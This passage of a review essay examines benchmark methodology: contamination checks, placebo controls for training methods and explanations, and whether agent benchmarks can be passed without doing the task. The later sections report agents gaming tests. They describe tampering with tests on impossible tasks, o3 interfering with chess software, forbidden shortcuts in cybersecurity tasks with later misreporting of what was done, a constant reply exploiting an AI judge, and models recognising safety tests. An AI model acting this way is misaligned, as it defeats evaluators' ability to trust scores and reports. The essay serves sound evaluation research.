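Some rewrites are too demanding to test for contamination. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to competition problems, including ciphers and reversed text. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Solving a problem written backwards also requires decoding it, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model had memorised the original. All the models performed fairly well when only words were substituted.

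### What rewording can't detect

Published in September 2026, *CleanScore* tries to measure how much a model gains from having seen the exact wording of a question. Opoku and Banahene took 200 GSM8K questions and prepared two new versions of each, with different wording but the same numbers and answer. The model's score on the public version minus its average score on the new ones is the gap, Δ. The gap has two parts:

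Δ = τ + *b*

Here τ is the advantage from exposure to the public wording, and *b* is the gap that rewriting would cause even without that exposure. To estimate *b*, they wrote 60 problems that had never been public and reworded them in the same way. These problems serve as a negative control because no model can have seen any version of them. They assume that *b* is about the same for the public and the new problems, within two percentage points in their main analysis.

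OLMo-2-7B scored 72.0% on the public versions and 70.5% on the new ones, a gap of 1.5 points. Its gap on the private problems was 1.7 points, so it showed no sign of an advantage from exposure. None of the five open models tested showed such an advantage on either GSM8K or ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

The researchers then checked whether their method could find contamination they had introduced themselves, by training two very small models on some of the public questions. Compared with training on similar arithmetic problems, training on the public questions widened the gap by 2.0 points in the first model (interval 0.6 to 3.4) and by 4.3 points in the second (interval −1.8 to 10.4), so exposure was clearly detectable only in the first. The full method is also insensitive. In simulations, it flagged a ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits of GSM8K, mainly because 60 private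 problems give an imprecise estimate of *b*.

Comparing scores on original and rewritten questions can miss most of the benefit a model gets from training on those questions. Opoku and Banahene trained four models, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on the public wording of 100 questions. Relative to questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25.2 points on the wording the models had seen and by 19.2 points on new wordings of the same questions. Comparing the two wordings measures only the 6-point difference, so it misses about 76% of the benefit (interval 50% to 113%). One model gained more on the new wordings than on the old ones, so its gap was in the wrong direction.

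A model that has memorised benchmark answers can keep its score when the questions are reworded, because the answers stay the same. On ARC, the reworded versions kept the same answer options too. Training one model on the questions and answers raised its accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and 51 points on the new wording. A stable score after rewording therefore can't rule out contamination. Changing the numbers in a question makes a memorised answer useless, but researchers then have to keep the arithmetic equally hard.

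### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

Multiple-choice questions often have no numbers to change. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that remembers the original answer can no longer find it in the list.

One study tested models on rewritten questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and from a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been published. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU. GPT-4o fell from 84% to 58%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%. Models trained to reason at length lost less. For example, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%.

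The researchers interpret these losses as evidence that the models rely heavily on memorisation, but their control suggests that contamination was not the main cause. On the unpublished exam, where models can't have memorised the questions, the average loss was still 50%. The difference of seven percentage points between the exams might come from contamination, but they also differ in subject and difficulty. Models could still have used remembered facts on the unpublished exam, although such exams are partly meant to test the use of facts.

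GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A tendency to avoid "none of the others" can explain a score below chance, while failure to remember the answer can't. Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that this option is usually wrong when it appears in exams, so models may have learned not to choose it.

The new question also calls for a different kind of judgement. A solver could answer the original by picking the best option without being sure that the others were wrong, but now it has to reject all three. If it judges each wrong option correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject all three only 73% of the time.

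*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) supports this objection, reporting that a "none of the above" option lowers models' scores even when they have the necessary knowledge. In one example, GPT-4o chose wrongly although it had the knowledge to rule out both DNA and triglycerides as steroids. This kind of option can also make questions harder for people. Sánchez Salido and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show how much of the drop is specific to models. A useful control would be to replace a wrong option with "none of the others", keep the original answer, and see whether scores change.

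### Questions with no published answer

One way to avoid memorised questions is to generate new ones for each test. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, describe programs that generate problems and compute the correct answers for 44 tasks, such as sorting numbers and solving Sudoku puzzles. They estimate that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. If a training set contained 10¹² of them, a new problem would have at most a one in a thousand chance of being among them. A model may still have practised the same kind of puzzle many times, but Srivastava and colleagues count what it learns from that as genuine ability.

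Unsolved problems are a more demanding test because a model can't have memorised their solutions. Attempted proofs used to be difficult to judge, since a proof of a hard conjecture can contain an error that takes experts months to find. Writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, largely avoids this difficulty.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Earlier that month, a system running another Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing. That proof also has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson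 writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through and understood it.

These results refute the claim that language models can only recite. The models may have used known techniques and results, but mathematicians do that too, and nobody had combined them into these proofs before. Alpöge, who guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, deserves some of the credit for that proof. According to an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude moved far ahead only near the end.

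The proofs don't show how often such attempts succeed, because a list of solved problems leaves out the failures, while a benchmark score counts every question. Lean can also check a model's steps as it works, which is seldom possible in medicine or law, so success in mathematics may not carry over to those fields. The proofs also don't validate the same models' scores on public benchmarks. A model that can prove a new theorem may still have memorised much of GSM8K, which would inflate its score there.

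## Does an improvement survive when its claimed cause is replaced by a placebo?

When developers report that a new training method or prompt improved a model, the cause of the improvement also needs checking. Suppose a model's score rises by ten points after training with a new kind of feedback. The feedback may have helped, but so may the extra training or practice with the answer format. To separate these explanations, researchers can use a placebo that keeps the procedure, length, format and amount of computation the same and replaces only the part claimed to cause the improvement with random or mismatched material.

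The comparison works best with three conditions. If a model scores 50% with no intervention, 58% with the placebo and 60% with the real method, the method adds ten percentage points, but only two of them depend on the claimed cause.

### Forecasting without the language model

The crudest version of the test removes the claimed cause. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Mingtian Tan and colleagues examined three systems that used language models to forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. Each system converted past measurements into a form the language model could process, then converted the model's output into a forecast. The researchers removed the language model or replaced it with a single small network layer, then retrained the rest of the system.

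Removing the language model did not make forecasts worse overall. The researchers compared each system with three simplified versions of it on 13 datasets, using two measures of error, which gave 26 comparisons per system. At least one simplified version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for one system, 22 for another and 19 for the third. But if all four versions were equally good, this would happen by luck in about 19 or 20 of the 26. The results are therefore better evidence that removing the language model did no harm than that it helped.

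Removing the language model also makes the system much smaller, so it isn't a strict placebo. A language model with random starting weights is closer to a placebo because it has the same size and design but hasn't been trained on text. Tan and colleagues found that systems that started with random weights did about as well, after training, as those that started with a trained language model. The language models were GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama, both far weaker than current ones. The finding also doesn't apply to forecasters trained on numerical series from the start.

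### Examples with random labels

People often show a language model a few solved examples before asking a question. A prompt for classifying a film review, for instance, might contain several other reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in such prompts with random ones. Accuracy usually fell by less than five points and stayed well above the score with no examples, even for GPT-3, the largest model they tested.

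The examples with random labels still showed the model what kind of text to expect, which labels it could choose from and how to format its answer. When Min and colleagues changed the possible labels to unrelated English words, or took the example texts from a different source, accuracy often fell further. When there were only two possible labels, about half of the random ones were correct by chance.

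Later studies limited the finding. Kang Min Yoo and colleagues (2022) found that the importance of correct labels varied widely between tasks and prompts, which an average can hide. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were marked negative. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The largest followed the reversed labels and scored well below chance against the correct ones, so they were clearly using the labels. Random labels may do little harm on a familiar task because they give the model no consistent alternative to what it has already learned.

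### Training on random rewards

Many language models learn mathematics partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, the push on answer *i* is

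*A*_i = (*r*_i − *m*) / *s*,

where *r*_i is the answer's reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a push of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept this procedure and changed only the rule for rewarding answers. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model that scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

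| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, although a coin toss contains no information about which answers are right. The model already answering mostly correctly would not explain this gain, because most of the penalties, as well as most of the rewards, would then go to correct answers.

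Unlike Qwen models, Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that need few or no correct answers, which worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others. Many researchers had tested new kinds of reward mainly or only on Qwen models. A large gain on those models is weak evidence that a new reward works if random rewards also produce one.

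### Code, clipping and memorised answers

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. When the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered one Llama model's accuracy by 21.6 points.

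The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the way coin-toss rewards can strengthen a habit to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). The limits are usually 20% above and below the old probability. While the probability stays within them, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Clipping blocks further pushes up once the probability is above the upper limit, and further pushes down once it is below the lower limit, but still allows pushes in the opposite direction.

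Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only favour increases in the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either its lower limit of 0.4 or its upper limit of 0.6, so it gets no such consistent advantage. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

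The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs improved. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculated that the random pushes were at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution to an update. This calculation doesn't rule out clipping, because random pushes tend to cancel over hundreds of updates while a small bias adds up, so their training runs are better evidence against it.

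Wu and colleagues argue that the main cause is contamination. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. If the model has memorised the answers, training that strengthens its likely outputs could make it give those answers more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence. After training on spurious rewards, the model was more certain of the answers but worse at predicting the text of the questions, and certain layers seem to trigger the recall of memorised solutions.

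To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME mathematics contest also fit the explanation. Random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 contest. But on the 2025 contest, which was written after the models' training data ended, no substitute for correct rewards added more than 4.5 points.

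But Wu and colleagues' new test differed from MATH-500 in more than contamination. Its problems were long calculations whose answers often had many decimal places, so the model almost never got one exactly right. The researchers therefore gave partial reward for answers close to the correct one, but they define the random reward as either 0 or 1, so the placebo no longer had the same format as the real reward.

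Chen and colleagues think that the strength of the model matters more. They saw gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose *n* of a group of *G* answers are correct. With correct rewards, those answers' rewards exceed the group average by a total of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. With random rewards, this total is zero on average. A model that gets most answers right therefore loses less when random rewards replace correct ones. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct, but only 1.75 when 14 are.

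This explains why training is more stable for strong models, but not why they improve, since the average push towards correct answers is still zero. The two models are also poor evidence against contamination, because QwQ comes from the same developers as Qwen, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models behind their version of Llama showed contamination on MATH-500.

### Random rewards on newly generated problems

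In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its original training, then trained each copy with correct or random rewards. They generated their own arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't easily explain the gains.

At the end of the main stage of training, on text mostly from the web, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by 4.3. After a little more training on selected, task-focused text, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for nearly all of that gain. Across the twelve checkpoints tested in this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points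 to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than ten points.

Mao and colleagues also took copies of the model from an earlier and a later stage of its training and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The quality of the answers can't explain this difference, so something the model learned between those stages must have made it more responsive. That could be a better grasp of arithmetic, or just more practice with problems of this type.

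The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared a narrow set of 100 prompts with a broad set of 10,000. They conclude that random rewards can help on a narrow set if the model already tends to answer such prompts correctly, but that on varied prompts they make the model less capable and its outputs more random.

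The 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* calls the cause of the gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination probably explains part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but Mao and colleagues' results make it unlikely that contamination explains all the gains from random rewards.

### Placebos with effects of their own

A placebo that works as well as the real method shows that the claimed ingredient wasn't needed for the gain, but something in the placebo may still have had an effect. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer in a set format. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23%.

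The instruction therefore affected the training even with no question to answer. It may have led the model to practise useful habits, or only to finish its answers in the format the scoring program could read. The 68.5% also overstates the typical effect because it comes from the run with the best test score. Selecting that run used the correct answers, which the random rewards were meant to keep out.

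Formatting may also explain some of Qwen's gains. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when they put each question in the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the level it had already reached without that format. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as they had gained by training on coin tosses.

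A fair comparison therefore needs a properly measured starting score as well as a placebo. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones. They argue that a training method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

Information meant to be false is sometimes true. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method that gives a model feedback on its earlier attempts before it tries again. With false feedback, the model was less accurate than with real feedback, but still more accurate than without the method. The paper's explanation is that the model usually got the hardest questions wrong, so feedback calling its answer wrong was often correct and led it to reconsider.

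### Error messages for the wrong program

When a model writes a program that fails its tests, developers often show it the error and ask it to try again. The second attempt may succeed because of the error message, or just because it is another attempt. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested this on small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. İşcan preregistered the study, fixing the comparisons and the criteria for success in advance. The study used 40 cases, each a programming task that had proved hard for a particular model, and allowed four attempts per case in every condition.

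In one experiment, the information about errors was in the prompt. The models solved 10 of the 40 cases with real information and 12 with a placebo that had the same layout but no information about the error. In the other experiment, İşcan trained the models on failed programs paired with their errors. Models trained on the real pairs solved 8 cases, models trained on errors reassigned to the wrong programs solved 10, and models without this training solved 8. A case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the public tests, so some of these programs might fail further tests.

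An early version of the prompt placebo would have made the real error messages look better than they were. It left out the programming task along with the error, so almost any prompt that included the task would have beaten it. İşcan noticed the fault in a pilot and restored the task.

The results give no sign that these models benefited from the content of the errors, but the study could only have detected a large benefit. Its criteria required at least five more solved cases (12.5% of the total) with real errors in the prompt than with the placebo. The statistical test also required a large difference. It counts only the cases solved in one condition but not the other. If *k* cases had been solved only with real errors and none only with the placebo, the *p*-value would have been 2^−*k*. With three planned comparisons, the strictest threshold was 0.05/3, or about 0.017, which requires *k*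 to be at least 6. İşcan therefore does not claim that real errors and placebos are equally good.

### Explanations written for another forecast

Explanations of a model's output can also be tested against a placebo. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity consumption. Language models wrote an explanation of each forecast, based on how much each input had contributed to it. Two language models acting as judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then estimated how far off the forecast was by choosing one of four bands, from under 5% to 30% or more. As a placebo, the judges sometimes received an explanation written for a different week.

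| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Written for another week | 0.458 | 3.90 |
| Written for this week | 0.479 | 3.95 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the judges more confident without making them more accurate, and that the mere presence of text caused the extra confidence. The evidence for that cause is suggestive. Real explanations clearly raised confidence compared with none (*p* = 0.002), but the effect of placebo explanations was borderline (*p* = 0.051). Real and placebo explanations did not differ significantly either (*p* = 0.12), but the content may still have contributed something.

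The accuracy result has a more basic weakness. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 belonged in the same band, so a judge who always chose that band would have scored 0.483, higher than the judges scored in any of the three conditions. If the judges could hardly do the task, even a good explanation was unlikely to raise their accuracy. The researchers could have checked this by including help that ought to work, such as a note that narrows the error to two bands. If accuracy had not risen even then, the test could not have shown whether explanations help.

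In a separate experiment, the explanations made judges worse at recognising unreliable forecasts. The researchers altered the inputs so that the forecasts became unreliable, then asked the judges whether to trust each one. Judges without an explanation recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts, while those with one recognised 15%. The experiment had no placebo, so it doesn't show whether the content of the explanations misled the judges or any fluent text would have.

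### How many cases and how many runs

Lukassen and colleagues estimate that real explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.24, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 2.28. For a starting accuracy of 45%, that interval corresponds to accuracies of roughly 36% to 65%. The data are therefore compatible with real explanations lowering accuracy considerably or raising it a great deal.

To show that two conditions are practically the same, researchers need to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that range. Lukassen and colleagues chose odds ratios from 0.84 to 1.20, which corresponds to about five percentage points, but their interval extends well beyond that range on both sides.

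Researchers need about 1,570 independent cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two accuracies near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a ten-point difference, they need about 390. Testing the same cases under both conditions can reduce these numbers, but the explanation study had only 60 forecasts.

When testing a training method, the number of training runs can matter more than the number of test questions. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with an average gain of 26.8 points, about half of the eight runs gained around 55 points, and the rest gained almost nothing on average. The 95% interval for the average gain therefore extends about 25 points on either side of it. More test questions would measure each trained model more precisely but hardly narrow that interval, because most of the variation comes from differences between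 training runs.

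## Can a benchmark for agents be passed without doing the task?

In İşcan's experiment with error messages, a computer ran tests on the model's program to decide whether each case was solved. Benchmarks for agents mostly work similarly. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites, until it considers a task finished. Most tasks can be done in many ways, so the benchmark scores the result instead of the steps. A scoring program may run tests on the agent's code, compare a database with the state it should be in, or look for a phrase in the agent's reply. Some benchmarks ask another language model to judge the reply.

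Passing a benchmark shows that an agent has the ability being tested only if the scorer correctly detects whether the task was done and the task requires that ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular benchmarks for both conditions. Seven had scorers that could be wrong about whether the task was done, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability or fail despite having it.

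### An agent that does nothing

The simplest way to check a scorer is to give it a null model, which should score close to zero. Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests. In the airline part, customers ask to change their bookings. Some requests break the airline's rules, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The scorer counts a refusal as correct if the booking database is unchanged at the end.

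For some tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes them. These make up 38% of the airline tasks, so the do-nothing agent scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In the retail part of the benchmark, they make up only 6% of the tasks.

GPT-4o could still be better at customer service than an agent that never replies. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 38 of which call for a refusal. An agent that completes 31 of the other 62 but correctly refuses only four of the forbidden requests scores 35%. Unlike the do-nothing agent, it can change a booking, but the total score doesn't show this. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would show the difference, because the do-nothing agent would score 100% on the tasks that call for a refusal and about zero on the rest.

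For a few τ-bench tasks, the scorer only checks whether the reply contains the right piece of text, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them. WebArena, which tests agents on using websites, includes some questions with no answer, and its AI judge accepted an empty reply to them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this fault and a similar one in text matching inflated WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

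A null model can't reveal a scorer that is too strict. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered the score of a leading open agent on those tasks by 28 points. Benchmark makers can catch such faults by running a reference solution known to be correct, which should always pass.

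### One reply to every question

A reply designed to fool AI judges can also succeed. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a null model that gave the same reply to every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares each reply with one from GPT-4 and picks the better one. The constant reply had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's usual adjustment for length.

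Unlike the do-nothing agent, this null model was built to exploit the judge. Its result shows that a high win rate was not proof of useful answers when somebody had a reason to cheat. It doesn't show that other models' scores were inflated, because an honest developer would be unlikely to submit such a reply by accident. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current judges may be harder or easier to fool.

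### Tasks with no honest solution

Even if an agent that does nothing scores zero on a benchmark, an agent that looks for shortcuts may be able to exploit it. Zhu and colleagues found that agents could tamper with the tests used to score them in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, and get 100% without doing any of the work. This finding doesn't show whether models actually do so.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by taking programming tasks that came with a written specification and a set of tests, and changing the tests to contradict the specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The agents could see the tests but were instructed to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

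Each task has two versions. In one, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the other, a correct test appears alongside a copy that expects something else, so the tests also contradict each other. The researchers had a language model make these changes. For tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, they then checked that both the official solution and an empty one failed, so they removed 8.8% of the tasks with one wrong test and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles, because it has no official solutions.

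The table gives the share of impossible tasks that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed.

| Tasks | Conditions | Passed by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one wrong test | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 54% |
| | Looser instructions | 66% |
| | Strict instructions and a way to stop | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one wrong test | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
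| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 1% |
| | Looser instructions | 92% |

The strict instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. But the agent couldn't stop, because the set-up returned the failed tests and prompted another attempt, up to ten times. When Zhong and colleagues gave the agents a phrase they could use to end the task and call for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Most of the cheating by these two models therefore depended on their being unable to stop. The change made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

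Some passes on the tasks with one wrong test may also have an innocent explanation. Descriptions of real bugs are often incomplete, and programmers use the tests to work out what is wanted. An agent could treat the altered test as a better guide than the description, despite instructions not to. Contradictory tests rule out this explanation, since no single behaviour satisfies them all. This may partly explain why GPT-5 passed fewer of those tasks.

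Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Other language models asked to find the cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

The research group Palisade had used a similar idea with chess, telling models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 never won fairly but interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs, and that the older o1-preview tried to interfere in 36%. Neither these rates nor GPT-5's can be used to correct a score on an ordinary benchmark, because an agent has less reason to cheat when it can do the task.

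### Cheating on tasks that can be solved

Researchers have to examine what agents did in each run to find out how much cheating affects ordinary scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for cybersecurity tasks that require a model to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. It counted an action as cheating if it was forbidden or out of scope and the model took it as a shortcut to the goal. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rates for five models over 475 runs each, which ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they said it was wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent about its actions can't replace reading the record of the run.

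Cheating can account for a large part of an agent's benchmark score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security firm Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the passes came from cheating. An instruction to solve the tasks legitimately did not end the cheating. A harsher instruction, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

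Kouremetis also reports that warnings increased cheating in four of the 22 models. The 1,518 runs amount to one attempt per model, task and prompt, so each model had 23 runs under each prompt. With so few runs, a couple of extra cases in four models could easily be chance.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a tool that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built to search the transcripts of its past evaluations. Kouremetis cites a US government figure of 0.3% for runs on Cybench, a widely used set of security tasks. The comparable figure in the Dreadnode study is 15.4%, the share of all runs that passed by cheating. These are different sets of runs, so the gap doesn't show that the earlier audit missed anything. But it does mean that a low rate from one audit may not hold for the next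 model or benchmark.

### Data with the signal removed

Some agents analyse data for a user, who supplies a table and a question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent chooses a method, runs it and writes a report. A scorer usually can't check the conclusion, because nobody knows the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by creating data for which the answer is known.

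One check is to shuffle every column of the table separately. Unlike shuffling only the labels, this breaks the relations among the inputs as well as their relation to the outcome. An agent that still finds an effect is responding to noise or to something outside the data, such as the wording of the question.

They combine this with five changes that should not affect the conclusion:

- adding irrelevant columns
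- replacing the column names with generic ones
- swapping the column names around while keeping the descriptions
- telling the agent that the answer is probably yes
- telling the agent that the answer is probably no

The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, answered each question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each harmless change, it analysed the real data 20 times and the shuffled data 20 times, which gave a total of 100 answers on the real data and 100 on the shuffled data.

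Two checks then compare the answers. The *Yes check* asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The *Overlap check* asks whether the answers on real data differ from those on shuffled data. If *f* is the distribution of answers on real data and *g* the distribution on shuffled data, their overlap is

OVL = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*,

which is 0 if the two never coincide and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues require it to be below 0.2.

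The first test of the method used artificial outcomes containing a known amount of signal. As the signal grew, the agent's answers became more positive and overlapped less with its answers on shuffled data. The exceptions were two datasets in which the real effect ran in the opposite direction to the one in the question. For those, the answers correctly became more firmly negative as the signal grew.

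They then applied the checks to 11 published datasets. Five passed both checks and five failed both, with average answers below 50. The agent wasn't necessarily wrong about the five that failed, since "no" may be the right answer. But every one of the 11 datasets got a "yes" in at least one run, which is a problem for a user who runs the agent only once.

The remaining dataset, on student-teacher ratios in schools, shows why there are two checks. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a dataset on mortgages, and both passed the Yes check. But the overlap was 0.280 for the schools and 0.102 for the mortgages, so only the mortgage dataset passed the Overlap check. This result depends on the limit the researchers chose, since 0.3 would have passed both datasets and 0.1 would have passed neither.

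When the agent found strong effects in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest *p*-value. Estimates of the agent's reliability were also poor. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions would give a more positive answer. The correlation between these estimates and the actual results was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

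Human analysts disagree too. When 29 teams analysed the red-card data for an earlier study, 76% of their reports amounted to a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's reports. Some of the agent's inconsistency may therefore come from questions the data don't clearly answer.

Swapping column names, one of the changes intended to be harmless, could mislead even a careful analyst about what a column contains, despite the available descriptions. In a separate analysis with a different agent system, this change tended to disturb the conclusions most. Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have seen the published datasets in training. A conclusion can also pass both checks and still be false, because shuffling every column removes the effect of a confounder along with everything else.

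Shuffling columns can also make the data unrealistic. A table of people might contain a five-year-old with a mortgage, and an agent that noticed this could answer no because the data were obviously scrambled. It would pass the Overlap check without showing that it can recognise the absence of an effect in realistic data. For future work, Rewolinski and colleagues suggest shuffles that preserve realistic relations among the inputs.

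### When the model recognises the test

Unlike Clever Hans, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, from *evaluation invariance*, behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A model can be highly aware and still invariant, in which case its test results remain a good guide to how it behaves outside tests.

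Models that can tell when they are being tested are now common. OpenAI says its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Constantin reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

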